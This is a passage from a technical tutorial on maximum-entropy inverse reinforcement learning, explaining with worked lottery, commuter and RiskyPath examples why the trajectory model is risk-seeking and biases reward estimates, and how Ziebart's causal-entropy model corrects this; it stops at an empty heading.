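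A commuter who likes risk and knows the true odds (Algorithm 1) makes the same choices as one who can trade reward for better odds (Equation 4), because the recursion is the same for both. After the choice, however, only the second commuter gets better odds than the true ones. The risk-seeking commuter is a noisy version of Howard and Matheson's agent, which always takes the action with the highest certainty equivalent.

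The exponential also ties the appetite for risk to how consistently the agent chooses. Multiplying all rewards by a factor w makes the model's agent less random, as a higher rationality parameter would. In the original units, however, the certainty equivalent of a gamble X is now

(1/w) · log E[exp(w·X)]

When w is close to zero, this value is close to the true average, but the agent acts almost at random. As w grows, it approaches the value of the best possible outcome. At w = 10, the commuter makes very few mistakes by the model's standards, but she treats the bridge as if it were certain to save 19 minutes, when it saves five on average. No value of w describes a person who chooses consistently and also weighs gambles at their true odds. This is a serious gap in a model of human behaviour, because a careful expert is the sort of demonstrator people would want a machine to learn from.

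### Reasoning backwards from success

Levine's tutorial on treating planning as statistical inference reaches the same formula without assuming that the agent likes risk or maximises entropy. For each time step, Levine adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable that records whether the step was "optimal", and sets the probability of a yes to exp(r(s,a)). This is a valid probability only if no reward is positive, but subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward ensures that. He then asks which trajectories are likely if every step was optimal. By Bayes' rule, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the probability of its transitions times the exponential of its total reward, as in Equation 4.

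Suppose the commuter picks her road by tossing a coin, and each day then counts as a success with a probability that depends on how the trip went. Subtracting 2 from each reward and taking the exponential gives success probabilities of 100 per cent for an open bridge, 14 per cent for the main road and 5 per cent for a closed bridge. If a researcher discards the unsuccessful days, the commuter crossed an open bridge on 76 per cent of the days that remain, which is the same figure that Equation 4 gives.

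Apart from a constant that depends on the number of actions, the partition function Z(s) is the probability that the trajectory from state s onwards is a success when the agent acts at random. The tilted dynamics are the probabilities of the next state given that the rest of the trajectory is a success. If the starting state is random, conditioning on success tilts its distribution too, so the agent is more likely to start in a favourable state.

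This is sound as an inference about the past. Someone who hears that the commuter had a good trip should conclude that the bridge was probably open. But the same probabilities become misleading when they are used to make or predict a decision. Everyone who has won the lottery bought a ticket, so buying one looks like a good plan if we consider only the winners. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) stresses that the inference in Levine's framework covers the agent's future observations as well as its future actions. The agent can carry out the actions it infers, but it can't make the inferred observations happen.

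Levine calls the resulting values "optimistic" and says that the agent may take extremely high risks as long as there is some chance of a high reward. In his account, the method in effect assumes that the agent controls the dynamics as well as its actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. Ziebart and colleagues gave the same interpretation in 2010, and both they and Levine correct the problem by holding the dynamics at their true values and letting only the policy vary.

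## What does the model predict in small worked examples?

The commuter's bridge is better on average than the other road. The trajectory model overestimates the bridge but still ranks the two roads correctly. In the two examples below, the risky action is worse on average than the safe one, so the model can also get the ranking wrong. Both examples use known rewards to calculate how often an agent would take the risk under each formula.

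### A lottery with poor odds

A player can accept a safe payment of 1 or take a gamble that pays 5 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so a player who always takes the better action never gambles. A Boltzmann-rational player, who uses the true odds, gambles 38 per cent of the time.

The trajectory model predicts 85 per cent. Only three trajectories are possible, and Equation 4 gives each a weight equal to the probability of its outcome times the exponential of its reward:

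| Trajectory | Reward | Probability of outcome | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the safe payment | 1 | 1 | e¹ = 2.72 | 14.7% |
| Gambles and wins | 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 · e⁵ = 14.84 | 80.4% |
| Gambles and loses | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 · e⁰ = 0.90 | 4.9% |

The weights add up to 18.46, and the two gambling trajectories account for 85.3 per cent of that total.

In the model, the gamble's value is the logarithm of the combined weight of its two outcomes, log(14.84 + 0.90) = 2.76. The prize of 5 contributes 2.70 of this, after a penalty of log 10 = 2.30 for turning a one-in-ten chance into a certainty. The losing outcome adds the other 0.06. The winning outcome has 14.84 of the total weight of 15.74, so a gambler in the model wins 94 per cent of the time, instead of the true 10 per cent.

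A real player can win at most 10 per cent of the time, and only by always gambling, but Equation 4 predicts that she wins 80 per cent of the time. Her average reward in the model is 4.17, although no real player can average more than 1. Even someone who always knew in advance whether the gamble would win could average only 1.4.

The model still predicts that the gamble is the more likely choice at much worse odds. On average, a gamble for a prize of 5 is worth more than the safe payment only if the chance of winning is above 20 per cent. In the trajectory model, the gamble is more likely to be chosen when p · e⁵ + (1 − p) is greater than e, which is true for any chance p above about 1.2 per cent. With a 1.2 per cent chance of winning, the gamble is worth about 0.06 on average.

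Algorithm 1 combines the trajectory model's choices with the true odds. Under this algorithm, the player also gambles 85 per cent of the time but wins only one gamble in ten, so she averages 0.57. She would average 0.75 if she chose between the two actions by tossing a coin.

### The same lottery under other formulas

The outcome-sample model (Equation 3) predicts that the player gambles 34.0 per cent of the time. Not gambling is always worth 1. In one draw out of ten, the gamble is worth 5, and the player gambles with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e¹), or 98.2 per cent. In the other nine, the gamble is worth 0, and she gambles with probability 1/(1 + e), or 26.9 per cent. The average is 0.1 · 0.982 + 0.9 · 0.269 = 0.340.

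This is slightly below the Boltzmann-rational player's 38 per cent, but the similarity is misleading. The player in the outcome-sample model wins 29 per cent of her gambles because she is much more likely to gamble when she is going to win. She wins on 9.8 per cent of all occasions, and a real player would have to gamble 98 per cent of the time to win that often. Her average reward of 1.15 is also impossible for anyone who can't see the draw in advance.

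A third formula leaves out the transition probabilities and makes a trajectory's probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), as if the world were deterministic. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from people, describes the 2008 model in this form. The weights are then 2.72 for the safe payment, 148.41 for winning and 1 for losing, so the player gambles 98.2 per cent of the time. The gamble's value is log(148.41 + 1) = 5.01, slightly more than the most it can pay.

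The formula without transition probabilities gives the same prediction whatever the odds, as long as winning is possible. If the chance of winning fell to one in a million, this formula would still predict that the player gambles 98.2 per cent of the time. Equation 4 would predict 26.9 per cent, because the penalty for such a rare win is 13.8 and a prize of 5 is too small to offset it. A Boltzmann-rational player would gamble at almost exactly that rate.

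The shortened formula's predictions also depend on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes into states. Suppose the safe payment is a banknote with one of a hundred serial numbers, and the model treats each number as a separate state. The safe action now has a hundred trajectories with a weight of 2.72 each, and the predicted probability of gambling falls from 98 to 35 per cent, even though the serial number doesn't affect the reward. Equation 4 multiplies each of these weights by the trajectory's probability of 1/100, so the total weight of the safe action stays the same.

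Rawat and Rust attribute the risk-seeking bias to the bonus that Shannon entropy gives to unpredictable outcomes. Suppose the lottery player faces the true odds and maximises her average reward plus the entropy of the whole trajectory. A one-in-ten draw has an entropy of 0.33, which raises the gamble's value to her from 0.5 to 0.83 and the chance that she takes it from 38 to 46 per cent. That increase is far too small to explain the trajectory model's 85 per cent.

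The error also gets worse when larger rewards make the player more consistent. A more consistent player who knows only the true odds should gamble less, but doubling the rewards raises the trajectory model's predicted chance of gambling from 85.3 to 99.7 per cent. Smaller rewards lower the prediction to a minimum of 48.9 per cent, when the rewards are about a sixth of their original size. If the rewards shrink further, the prediction rises back towards 50 per cent.

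In the outcome-sample model, doubling the rewards instead lowers the predicted chance of gambling from 34 to 21 per cent. Much larger rewards bring it close to 10 per cent, and the player then gambles exactly when she would win.

### RiskyPath: a shortcut with a disaster in it

In the second example, an agent can reach a goal with a reward of 1 by a two-step route that always works, or try a one-step shortcut. The shortcut leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state with a reward of −100, so its average reward is (1 − 100)/2 = −49.5. A Boltzmann-rational agent that used this average would take the shortcut about once in 10²² trips.

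Freire and colleagues call this layout RiskyPath and use it to check whether an algorithm handles random outcomes properly. Gleave and Toyer also use it, and describe it as a simplified version of an example from Ziebart's (2010) doctoral thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. The thesis develops the causal model for control problems and games.

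Suppose first that the goal pays once and that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The sure route has a weight of e. The shortcut has a weight of ½ · e for reaching the goal and ½ · exp(−C) for the disaster, where C is the size of the penalty. The trajectory model therefore takes the shortcut with probability

(½e + ½e⁻ᶜ) / (e + ½e + ½e⁻ᶜ)

The penalty appears only in the term ½e⁻ᶜ, which is positive and occurs in both the top and bottom of the fraction. Adding the same positive amount to both parts of a fraction below 1 makes it larger, so the probability is always above its value without that term, ½e / (e + ½e) = 1/3.

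So the model predicts that the agent takes the shortcut on at least a third of trips, however bad the disaster. The figure is 40.6 per cent if the bad state has zero reward, 33.4 per cent with a penalty of 5, and 33.3 per cent with a penalty of 100 or a million.

The floor depends on the shortcut's chance of success. The lucky shortcut and the sure route bring the same reward, but the lucky shortcut depends on a transition with probability ½, so the model gives it half the weight of the sure route. If the shortcut succeeded with probability p, the floor would be p/(1 + p). If it succeeded one time in a hundred, the model would still predict it for about 1 per cent of trips.

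In the trajectory model, these trips turn out well because the tilted dynamics reduce the chance of disaster on the shortcut from one half to about one in 10⁴⁴. Ziebart and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the extra penalty for overriding chance leads to "an unrealistic probability distribution", and RiskyPath is a clear example. A robot that followed the same choice probabilities in the real environment would meet the disaster on one trip in six. Its average reward would be −15.8, while the sure route always gives 1.

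The agent also takes the shortcut on many trips under the other two formulas. In the outcome-sample model, it is indifferent between the routes when the shortcut will succeed and avoids the shortcut when it will fail, so it takes the shortcut on 25 per cent of trips and has no disasters. Without transition probabilities, the sure route and a successful shortcut have equal weights, so the agent takes the shortcut half the time.

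In this version, the model still predicts the sure route twice as often as the shortcut. In the version that Freire and colleagues specify for their tests, it predicts the shortcut more often. Each episode in their version lasts five steps, and an agent that reaches the goal or the disaster stays there and receives that state's reward at every step. Reaching the goal one step sooner therefore adds a reward of 1. The lucky shortcut now has a weight of ½ · e, relative to 1 for the sure route, and the model predicts the shortcut on 58 per cent of trips.

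That figure compares only the direct routes. The specification also lets the agent wait at the middle state, and gives it two interchangeable actions once it has reached the goal. Over five states with an action in each, counting all of these trajectories separately raises the probability of the shortcut to 69 per cent. At the true odds the shortcut is worth −198 and the sure route 3. (The appendix misprints the shortcut's two results as the middle state and the goal, which would make it harmless. The main text and the diagram have the goal and the disaster.)

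### Discounting and the timing of the reward

Gleave and Toyer make a related claim about discounting, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ for a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. They argue that the trajectory model favours the shortcut if γ is small enough, even though the sure route is always better on average. Their primer contains two conventions for when the goal reward is received, and the claim is correct under only one of them.

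The disaster has almost no weight in this comparison. What matters is how much more the lucky shortcut earns than the sure route, after discounting. The penalty for a one-in-two outcome is log 2 = 0.693, so the model prefers the shortcut when its lead is greater than 0.693. (When γ is very close to zero, a disaster one step away also shrinks, but this does not change any of the results below.)

| When the goal pays | Lead of the lucky shortcut | Model prefers the shortcut |
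|---|---|---|
| Once, on the action that reaches it | 1 − γ | if γ is below 0.307 |
| Once, on the step after arrival | γ − γ² | never |
| At every step, from the step after arrival | γ | if γ is above 0.693 |
| At every step, from the action that reaches it | 1 | always |

The primer's definition of an agent's total reward assigns each reward to an action and the state it leads to. A successful shortcut reaches the goal on the first action, which is not discounted, so it is worth 1. The sure route reaches the goal on the second action, so it is worth γ. The model predicts the shortcut more often than the sure route when the difference, 1 − γ, exceeds log 2, which happens when γ is below 1 − log 2, or about 0.307. At this threshold, the sure route is worth 0.307 and the shortcut is still worth −49.5 on average. Even when γ is zero, the model predicts the shortcut on only 58 per cent of trips.

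In the trajectory formula itself, Gleave and Toyer use a reward that depends on the current state and action. If the goal's reward belongs to the goal state, the agent collects it one step later. The lucky shortcut is then worth γ and the sure route γ². Their difference is largest at γ = ½, where it is 0.25, well below the 0.693 that the model requires. The sure route therefore stays ahead at every γ above zero. A small discount factor does not change this because it shrinks both rewards.

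Giving a reward at every step, as in the tests by Freire and colleagues, can reverse the claim. If rewards begin on the step after arrival, the agent that arrives sooner receives one extra reward, with a discounted value of γ. The shortcut is then the better choice when the discount factor is large.

The threshold of 0.307 applies to a goal worth 1, and it describes an agent for whom a reward loses more than two thirds of its value with each step of delay. More valuable goals raise the threshold, so the problem also affects agents who discount much less steeply. If the goal is worth G and gives its reward once, on arrival, the lead is G · (1 − γ) and the threshold is 1 − 0.693/G, which is 0.93 for a goal worth 10 and 0.993 for a goal worth 100. With a goal worth 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the trajectory model predicts that the agent will take the shortcut on 58 per cent of trips, even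 though the shortcut is worth −45 to that agent and the sure route is worth 9.

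## What happens to the estimated rewards?

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates rewards from behaviour, so an error in predicting behaviour becomes an error in the estimated rewards. If the model overestimates how readily people gamble for a prize, it will underestimate how much the prize is worth to someone who gambles only occasionally.

The lottery player can accept a sure payment of 1 or gamble on a one-in-ten chance of 5. Suppose she is Boltzmann-rational and uses the true odds, so she gambles 37.75 per cent of the time. An analyst watches her play to estimate the prize. He already knows the odds, the sure payment and that losing pays nothing. The estimates for the lottery and the shortcut are calculated from the formulas, not measured in experiments. Unless stated otherwise, they assume unlimited plays, so none of the errors comes from a shortage of data.

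### Two estimates of one prize

Under the right model, the odds of gambling for a prize of x are exp(0.1x − 1). The observed odds are exp(−0.5), so an analyst using this model infers that x is 5.

Algorithm 1 uses the trajectory model's account of her choices, in which the gamble has a weight of 0.1 · eˣ + 0.9 and the sure payment a weight of e. It stops when the predicted odds of gambling equal the observed ones:

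(0.1 · eˣ + 0.9) / e = exp(−0.5)

This gives eˣ = 7.49 and a prize of 2.01. Any method that fits the model's action probabilities to her choices gives the same answer here, because she makes only one choice per play.

The other estimator maximises the probability that Equation 4 gives to complete plays, wins and losses included. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states this likelihood as the objective for learning a reward from an expert's control of an industrial process. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supply an efficient algorithm that computes its gradient exactly. At the maximum, the model's share of plays that end in a win has to equal the observed share, which is a tenth of 37.75 per cent:

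0.1 · eˣ / (0.1 · eˣ + 0.9 + e) = 0.03775

The solution is a prize of 0.35. So the exact method does worse here than the approximate one, and more data would not help.

### Why a loss counts as evidence

The trajectory model is the product of a policy π and the tilted dynamics P̃, so the logarithm of a trajectory's probability is

log P(τ) = Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + Σ log P̃(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

The tilted dynamics P̃ depend on the reward, so under the exact likelihood, every random outcome counts as evidence about what the player wants. With the true dynamics in place of P̃, the sum over outcomes would not depend on the reward, which is why Gleave and Toyer treat it as a constant when they derive the likelihood of the causal model.

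With a prize of 2.01, the trajectory model matches how often she gambles but predicts that she wins 45 per cent of her gambles, when she wins only 10 per cent. Under the model, someone who valued the prize that much would win more often, so maximising the exact likelihood lowers the estimated prize to account for her losses. At 0.35, the model predicts that she wins 14 per cent of her gambles, but also that she gambles on only 28 per cent of plays, which is less often than she does. The estimate is a compromise between her choices and her luck, and matches neither how often she gambles nor how often she wins.

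Snoswell and colleagues use an extreme case to prove that Algorithm 1 does not compute Equation 4's expected feature totals. Suppose every action leads to every state with equal probability. Algorithm 1 then produces the same visit counts whatever the reward, whereas Equation 4 predicts more visits to the states that the agent likes. Snoswell and colleagues call Algorithm 1's totals incorrect. They are incorrect for Equation 4 but correct for the real environment, where the agent can't influence which states it visits. If rewards depend only on the state, maximising the exact likelihood gives every state the same reward, because the agent visits them all equally often. Algorithm 1 gives the more sensible answer that every reward fits the agent's behaviour.

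One experiment by Snoswell and colleagues fits this account. They generated demonstrations from optimal policies in FrozenLake, a small simulated task in which an agent tries to cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole. Even the best policy reaches the goal in only about 82 per cent of episodes. They scored each learned reward by how much value an agent would lose by optimising it. With the exact likelihood, the loss levelled off above zero as they added demonstrations, but it fell to zero when they kept only the successful episodes. The demonstrator had chosen just as well in the failed episodes, but under the trajectory model, a fall counts partly as evidence that the demonstrator didn't mind falling.

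With 50 unfiltered demonstrations, the exact method still had a lower loss than Algorithm 1 on this task, 55 against 634. Algorithm 1 did better on the lottery, so neither estimator is always closer to the truth.

### The direction of the error

The error can raise or lower an estimate, depending on which reward is unknown. The table shows the results of repeating the calculation with a different quantity unknown each time and the others fixed at their true values. Its last row uses a version of RiskyPath with a mild penalty.

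| Unknown reward | True value | Algorithm 1 | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery: the sure payment | 1 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Lottery: winning | 5 | 2.01 | 0.35 |
| Lottery: losing | 0 | no finite value | 2.31 |
| Shortcut: the bad outcome | −0.3 | −2.12 | 0.52 |

The two methods give the same estimate for the sure payment, because receiving it involves no luck, but that estimate is far too high. The trajectory model assigns the gamble a value of 2.76, and the player usually turns the gamble down, so the model assigns the sure payment an even higher value.

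The two estimates differ most in the reward for losing. She gambles less often than a prize of 5 would suggest, and Algorithm 1 can account for this only by making the reward for losing negative. That isn't enough, because the winning trajectory alone would keep the predicted rate of gambling at 84.5 per cent even if losing were infinitely bad. The exact likelihood treats her as able to influence whether she wins, so it can fit her losses on 34 per cent of all plays only by making the reward for losing positive.

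In the shortcut example, a sure route brings a reward of 1. The shortcut brings the same reward half the time and −0.3 otherwise, so it is worth 0.35 on average, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes it on 34.3 per cent of trips. Algorithm 1 looks for a bad outcome x that satisfies

(½ · e + ½ · eˣ) / e = exp(0.35 − 1)

and finds −2.12, a penalty seven times too large. Because the trajectory model's agent mostly avoids bad outcomes by luck, only a severe penalty can explain even a little caution. The estimate is also very sensitive. If the true value were −0.38 instead of −0.3, the demonstrator would take the shortcut on 33.4 per cent of trips, less than one percentage point fewer, but the estimate would fall to −4.76.

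When the disaster's true value is −0.386, her shortcut rate falls to one third, and the trajectory model can't predict a lower rate. If the disaster is any worse, no penalty fits her behaviour. Algorithm 1 always predicts more shortcuts than the data contain and keeps increasing the penalty, so its final estimate would be determined by the stopping rule or a limit on the size of the weights. The original RiskyPath, with its disaster of −100, is far beyond this point.

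The exact likelihood errs the other way. The demonstrator meets the bad outcome on 17 per cent of trips, more often than the model predicts for someone who dislikes it, so the estimated reward for that outcome is 0.52. This method's estimates have no lower limit, because it matches the frequency of the bad outcome rather than that of the shortcut. With a true value of −100 and enough data to measure events that almost never happen, it would give about −49, but the model would still predict the shortcut on a third of trips.

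### When any reward is allowed

So far the analyst has known all the rewards but one. If he also has to estimate what losing is worth, maximising the exact likelihood gives winning and losing the same value, 0.5. The sure payment is still worth 1. With these rewards, the model reproduces the frequency of every possible play, so no other estimate can have a higher likelihood.

The general result takes two lines. If a demonstrator follows a policy π in the real world, each trajectory has a probability equal to its transition probabilities times the product of π(aₜ|sₜ). The trajectory model gives it the same transition probabilities times exp(R(τ))/Z. With unlimited data, the likelihood is highest when the two agree for every trajectory. The transition probabilities cancel, leaving

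R̂(τ) = Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + constant

where R̂ is the estimated reward. For the lottery, the logarithms are −0.474 for the sure payment and −0.974 for the gamble. Adding 1.474 to both gives 1 and 0.5. The outcome does not appear in the formula, so winning and losing must receive the same reward.

The estimated reward therefore records how often the demonstrator chose each action, but not which outcomes she hoped for. It also removes the tilt in the dynamics. If the reward for an action is log π(a|s), the backward sweep gives every state a value of log Σ π(a|s) = log 1 = 0. All outcomes are then equally valuable, so the tilted dynamics are the same as the true ones. In effect, the model treats people as able to choose their luck, so when the demonstrator's luck is only average, the fitted reward gives her no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

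Gleave and Toyer derive the same log-policy reward for an adversarial method. The result needs only one reward for each state and action (and time step, if the policy changes over time), not one for each trajectory. But the true reward of a lottery prize is attached to an outcome, so an analyst who allows rewards only for outcomes has to explain choices by those rewards, as in the single-prize estimates.

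With limited data, luck affects the estimates again. Suppose the player gambles on 38 of 100 plays and wins six times, when the expected number of wins is about four. Maximising the exact likelihood then gives estimated rewards of 0.97 for winning and 0.44 for losing. If she never wins, which happens in about one in fifty such runs, the estimate for winning has no lower limit.

Algorithm 1 can't separate the two outcomes at all, because the player's choices only determine their combined weight:

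0.1 · exp(win) + 0.9 · exp(lose) = 1.65

Rewards of 0.5 for winning and 0.5 for losing satisfy this condition, as do 2.01 and 0, but the true rewards of 5 and 0 do not. No pair that satisfies it has a reward for winning above 2.80, so allowing more freedom still does not make it possible to recover the true rewards.

### What the record leaves out

Research on learning from people's comparisons helps to explain why the log-policy reward can be useful even though it ignores outcomes. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) distinguish between judging a stretch of behaviour by its results and judging it by the quality of its decisions. A model that adds up rewards can favour a bad decision with a lucky result, "like buying a lottery ticket". To judge the decision, they subtract luck, defined as the reward and future value that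 followed an action minus the average expected from it. In the lottery, winning gives a reward of 5 and luck of 4.5, while losing gives a reward of 0 and luck of −0.5. Subtracting luck from reward leaves 0.5 in both cases, as in the unrestricted estimate.

The same holds over many steps for a demonstrator who follows the causal model of 2010. She chooses in proportion to exp(Q), where Q is the immediate reward plus the true average of the next state's soft-maximum value V. Taking logarithms gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Summed along a trajectory without discounting, the V terms cancel except for luck and the starting value:

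Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) = R(τ) − V(s₀) − Σ luck

Luck is the value of the state the agent reached minus the average value of the states it might have reached. It averages to zero under any policy, as long as the dynamics stay the same. Every policy's average estimated reward therefore differs from its average true reward by the same constant, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

An ordinary planner can safely use such a reward in the environment where the analyst learned it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about preference learning. If people judge the quality of decisions but the algorithm assumes that they add up rewards, it learns the optimal advantage, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. Using the exact advantage as a reward keeps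 the same optimal policies. It also makes planning unnecessary, since the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward.

This reassurance depends on how the demonstrator chooses. In the example of three equally good routes, a driver who chooses at each junction by the value of the best continuation takes the separate route half the time. The log-policy estimate then gives that route 0.69 more reward than the others, though the driver values all three equally. This error occurs even when the environment has no randomness.

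### In what sense are the estimates optimistic?

The trajectory model's optimism is in its assumed dynamics, so its estimate of a prize's value can be too low rather than too high. If winning were as easy as the model assumes, a player who valued the prize at 5 would rarely turn down the gamble, so frequent refusals lead to a lower estimate.

When the choice is between a sure payment and a gamble, Algorithm 1's errors make an ordinary planner, which uses average rewards, more cautious. If the demonstrator usually takes the sure payment, the fitted model assigns the gamble a lower value than the payment. The gamble's average reward can't exceed that value, so the planner also takes the payment. If the demonstrator usually gambles, the gamble's average reward may still be below the sure payment, in which case the planner takes the payment even though she wouldn't usually.

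If the prize is raised to 20, the gamble is worth 2 on average, twice the sure payment, and a Boltzmann-rational player takes it 73 per cent of the time. Algorithm 1 estimates the prize at 4.17. A planner that uses this reward with the true odds values the gamble at 0.42 and never takes it, so it earns 1 per play instead of an average of 2. The trajectory model's own policy would have matched the player's 73 per cent, because the model's mistaken account of luck cancels the error in the reward.

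Freire and colleagues warn that an algorithm that mishandles chance may do the opposite and infer a reward that favours the risky path. This can happen with the exact likelihood. When the reward for losing is the unknown, the method estimates it at 2.31, so the original gamble for a prize of 5 appears to be worth 2.58 on average, when it is really worth 0.5. A planner with that reward would always gamble, although the player declined on 62 per cent of plays.

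### When the odds change

One reason to learn a reward, and not just copy behaviour, is to use it in new circumstances, such as when the chance of winning the prize rises. With the true reward of 5 for the prize, an ordinary planner gambles once that chance exceeds 20 per cent. With an estimate of 2.01, it gambles only once the chance exceeds 49.7 per cent. With either of the exact likelihood's estimates, 0.35 for the prize or 0.5 for both outcomes, it does not gamble even when a win is certain.

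Keeping the trajectory model's policy does not solve the problem when the odds change. At even odds, with the estimated prize of 2.01, the policy predicts that the player will gamble on 61 per cent of plays, but she would gamble on 82 per cent. The errors in the prize and the policy cancelled only at the odds that produced the data.

Some of this difficulty would remain even with a perfect model of the player. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a causal-model policy can't be used to tell apart rewards that have the same average over next states. In the lottery, any pair of rewards that averages 0.5 produces the same behaviour, whether it is 5 for winning and 0 for losing, 0.5 for both, or −4 for winning and 1 for losing. At even odds, these pairs would make the gamble worth 2.5, 0.5 and −1.5. Skalse and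 Abate also show that if the dynamics change at all, rewards that fit the same behaviour can rank policies in opposite orders.

The same ambiguity makes the assumed odds matter. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the assumed dynamics removes any useful guarantee about the inferred reward. For example, a reward of 900.5 for winning and −99.5 for losing averages 0.5 if the chance of winning is 10 per cent, but 10.5 if it is 11 per cent. These are worst cases that rely on allowing rewards of any size and sign. Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the possible rewards in advance may avoid some of them.

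In the lottery, such a limit works well for an analyst with the right model of choice. If he knows that losing pays nothing but thinks the chance of winning is 11 per cent when it is 10, he estimates the prize at 4.55. Given the correct odds and the same zero reward for losing, Algorithm 1 produces an estimate of 2.01, and the exact trajectory likelihood produces 0.35.

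## How does conditioning on actions remove the bias?

Ziebart and colleagues removed the bias in 2010 by fitting only the probability of each action, given what the agent has seen so far. Their causal model uses the true probability of each outcome given the state and the action that led to it.

### What an action may depend on

The difference starts with two ways of writing the probability of a sequence of actions A, given a sequence of states S. The ordinary conditional probability is

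P(A|S) = Π P(aₜ | all states, earlier actions)

Each factor includes states that come after the action. If the evening news reports whether the commuter's bridge was open, whichever road she took, P(A|S) can give different probabilities of her taking the bridge on open and closed days, as the outcome-sample model does (88 and 27 per cent). Those probabilities are fine for someone who hears the news and wants to guess which road she took, but they don't describe her choice, because she makes it in the morning, before the news.

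The causally conditioned probability, an idea from information theory, leaves the later states out:

P(A‖S) = Π P(aₜ | states up to t, earlier actions)

Open and closed days look the same at the junction, so the commuter now has a single probability of taking the bridge.

Causal entropy is the expected uncertainty of actions under this second form:

H(A‖S) = E[ −Σ log P(aₜ | states up to t, earlier actions) ]

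Causal entropy is never smaller than ordinary conditional entropy, since information about the future can only reduce uncertainty. If the commuter took the bridge on 88 per cent of open days and 27 per cent of closed ones, her choice would have an entropy of 0.68 in the morning and 0.47 after the news. In the lottery the gap is as wide as it can be, because the result of each play (a win, a loss or the safe payment) shows what the player did. The conditional entropy is therefore zero for every policy, and maximising it would give the modeller no guidance.

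Causal conditioning does not remove the bias by itself. Any distribution over trajectories splits into two causally conditioned parts:

P(S,A) = P(A‖S) · P(S‖A)

The second part is the product of the probabilities of each state, given the earlier states and actions. Equation 4 splits the same way, into a policy and the tilted dynamics. The bias goes away only when the modeller also holds the second part at its true value.

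### The optimisation problem

Ziebart and colleagues state the problem in three lines:

- maximise H(A‖S) over the probabilities of actions
- subject to the model's expected feature totals being equal to the demonstrated ones
- given P(S‖A), the true dynamics

The third line is the correction. The dynamics are a known input to the problem. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013), a later journal version, describes the task as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one.

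The same form covers agents that see only part of the state. For example, a mechanic who tests a car's parts one at a time knows only the results so far, so the modeller conditions each of her actions on those results instead of on the car's true condition.

Whether the problem is convex, and so has no false optima for an algorithm to get stuck in, depends on the variables used. Expected feature totals depend on products of action probabilities along a trajectory, so they are linear in the whole product P(A‖S) but not in the separate factors π(a|s). This is why Ziebart and colleagues call the problem convex, while Gleave and Toyer write that it generally isn't, as do Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024) in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games*. Anahtarci and colleagues get a convex problem by working with the discounted frequency of each state and action. The search for the reward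 weights is convex whichever variables are used.

### The corrected recursion

We can solve the problem by attaching a multiplier θ to the matching constraint, as in the deterministic derivation. For a given θ, we then find the policy that maximises expected total reward plus causal entropy, working backwards from the last action.

Suppose each action a in some state has a value Q(a). For any policy π,

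Σ π(a) · [Q(a) − log π(a)] = log Σ exp(Q(a)) − KL(π‖π*)

where π*(a) is proportional to exp(Q(a)). The divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore π*, and the best achievable score is the soft maximum, log Σ exp(Q(a)). Call this score V(s).

Now move one step back. Action a brings its immediate reward, the environment draws the next state s' with its true probability, and the best score from there is V(s'). Between the action and the next state there is nothing for the modeller to optimise, so the value of the action contains a plain average:

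Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) · V(s')

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s,a))

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The trajectory model differs only in the first line, where it has log Σ P(s'|s,a) · exp(V(s')) instead of the average. Conditioning on actions replaces this log of an average of exponentials with an average of the values themselves. This is the same as replacing the ordinary mean of the partition functions Z with their geometric mean. In the lottery, winning has a Z of e⁵ = 148.4 and losing has a Z of 1. Weighted by the odds, the ordinary mean is 15.74 and the geometric mean is 148.4^0.1 = 1.65.

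Ziebart and colleagues point out that replacing the soft maximum with an ordinary maximum turns the recursion into value iteration, the standard method for finding an optimal policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces that method to Richard Bellman's 1957 work. The causal agent is thus a noisy version of a planner that maximises average reward, while Algorithm 1's agent is a noisy version of Howard and Matheson's risk-seeker.

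The forward sweep of the 2008 algorithm already used the true transition probabilities, so the only line of code that has to change is the one in the backward sweep that averages over next states. Both sweeps then describe the same agent, and the exact gradient is the demonstrated feature totals minus the predicted ones, provided the demonstrated totals are averages under the true dynamics.

### The examples again

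The lottery involves only one decision, so the causal model's player is the Boltzmann-rational player, who gambles on 37.8 per cent of plays. She wins 10 per cent of her gambles, because the model cannot change the odds, and averages 0.81 per play, which a real player could achieve.

The commuter takes the bridge on 62 per cent of days, finds it open half the time and saves an average of 3.1 minutes a day, compared with the 14.8 minutes given by Equation 4.

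The causal model also includes the full expected penalty for the disaster on the risky shortcut. When the goal gives a reward of 1 once, a penalty of C lowers the shortcut's value by C/2. The causal model predicts the shortcut on 37.8 per cent of trips if the bad state has no penalty, 4.7 per cent with a penalty of 5 and 0.4 per cent with a penalty of 10. The trajectory model's prediction never falls below a third of trips.

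### A guarantee for predictions

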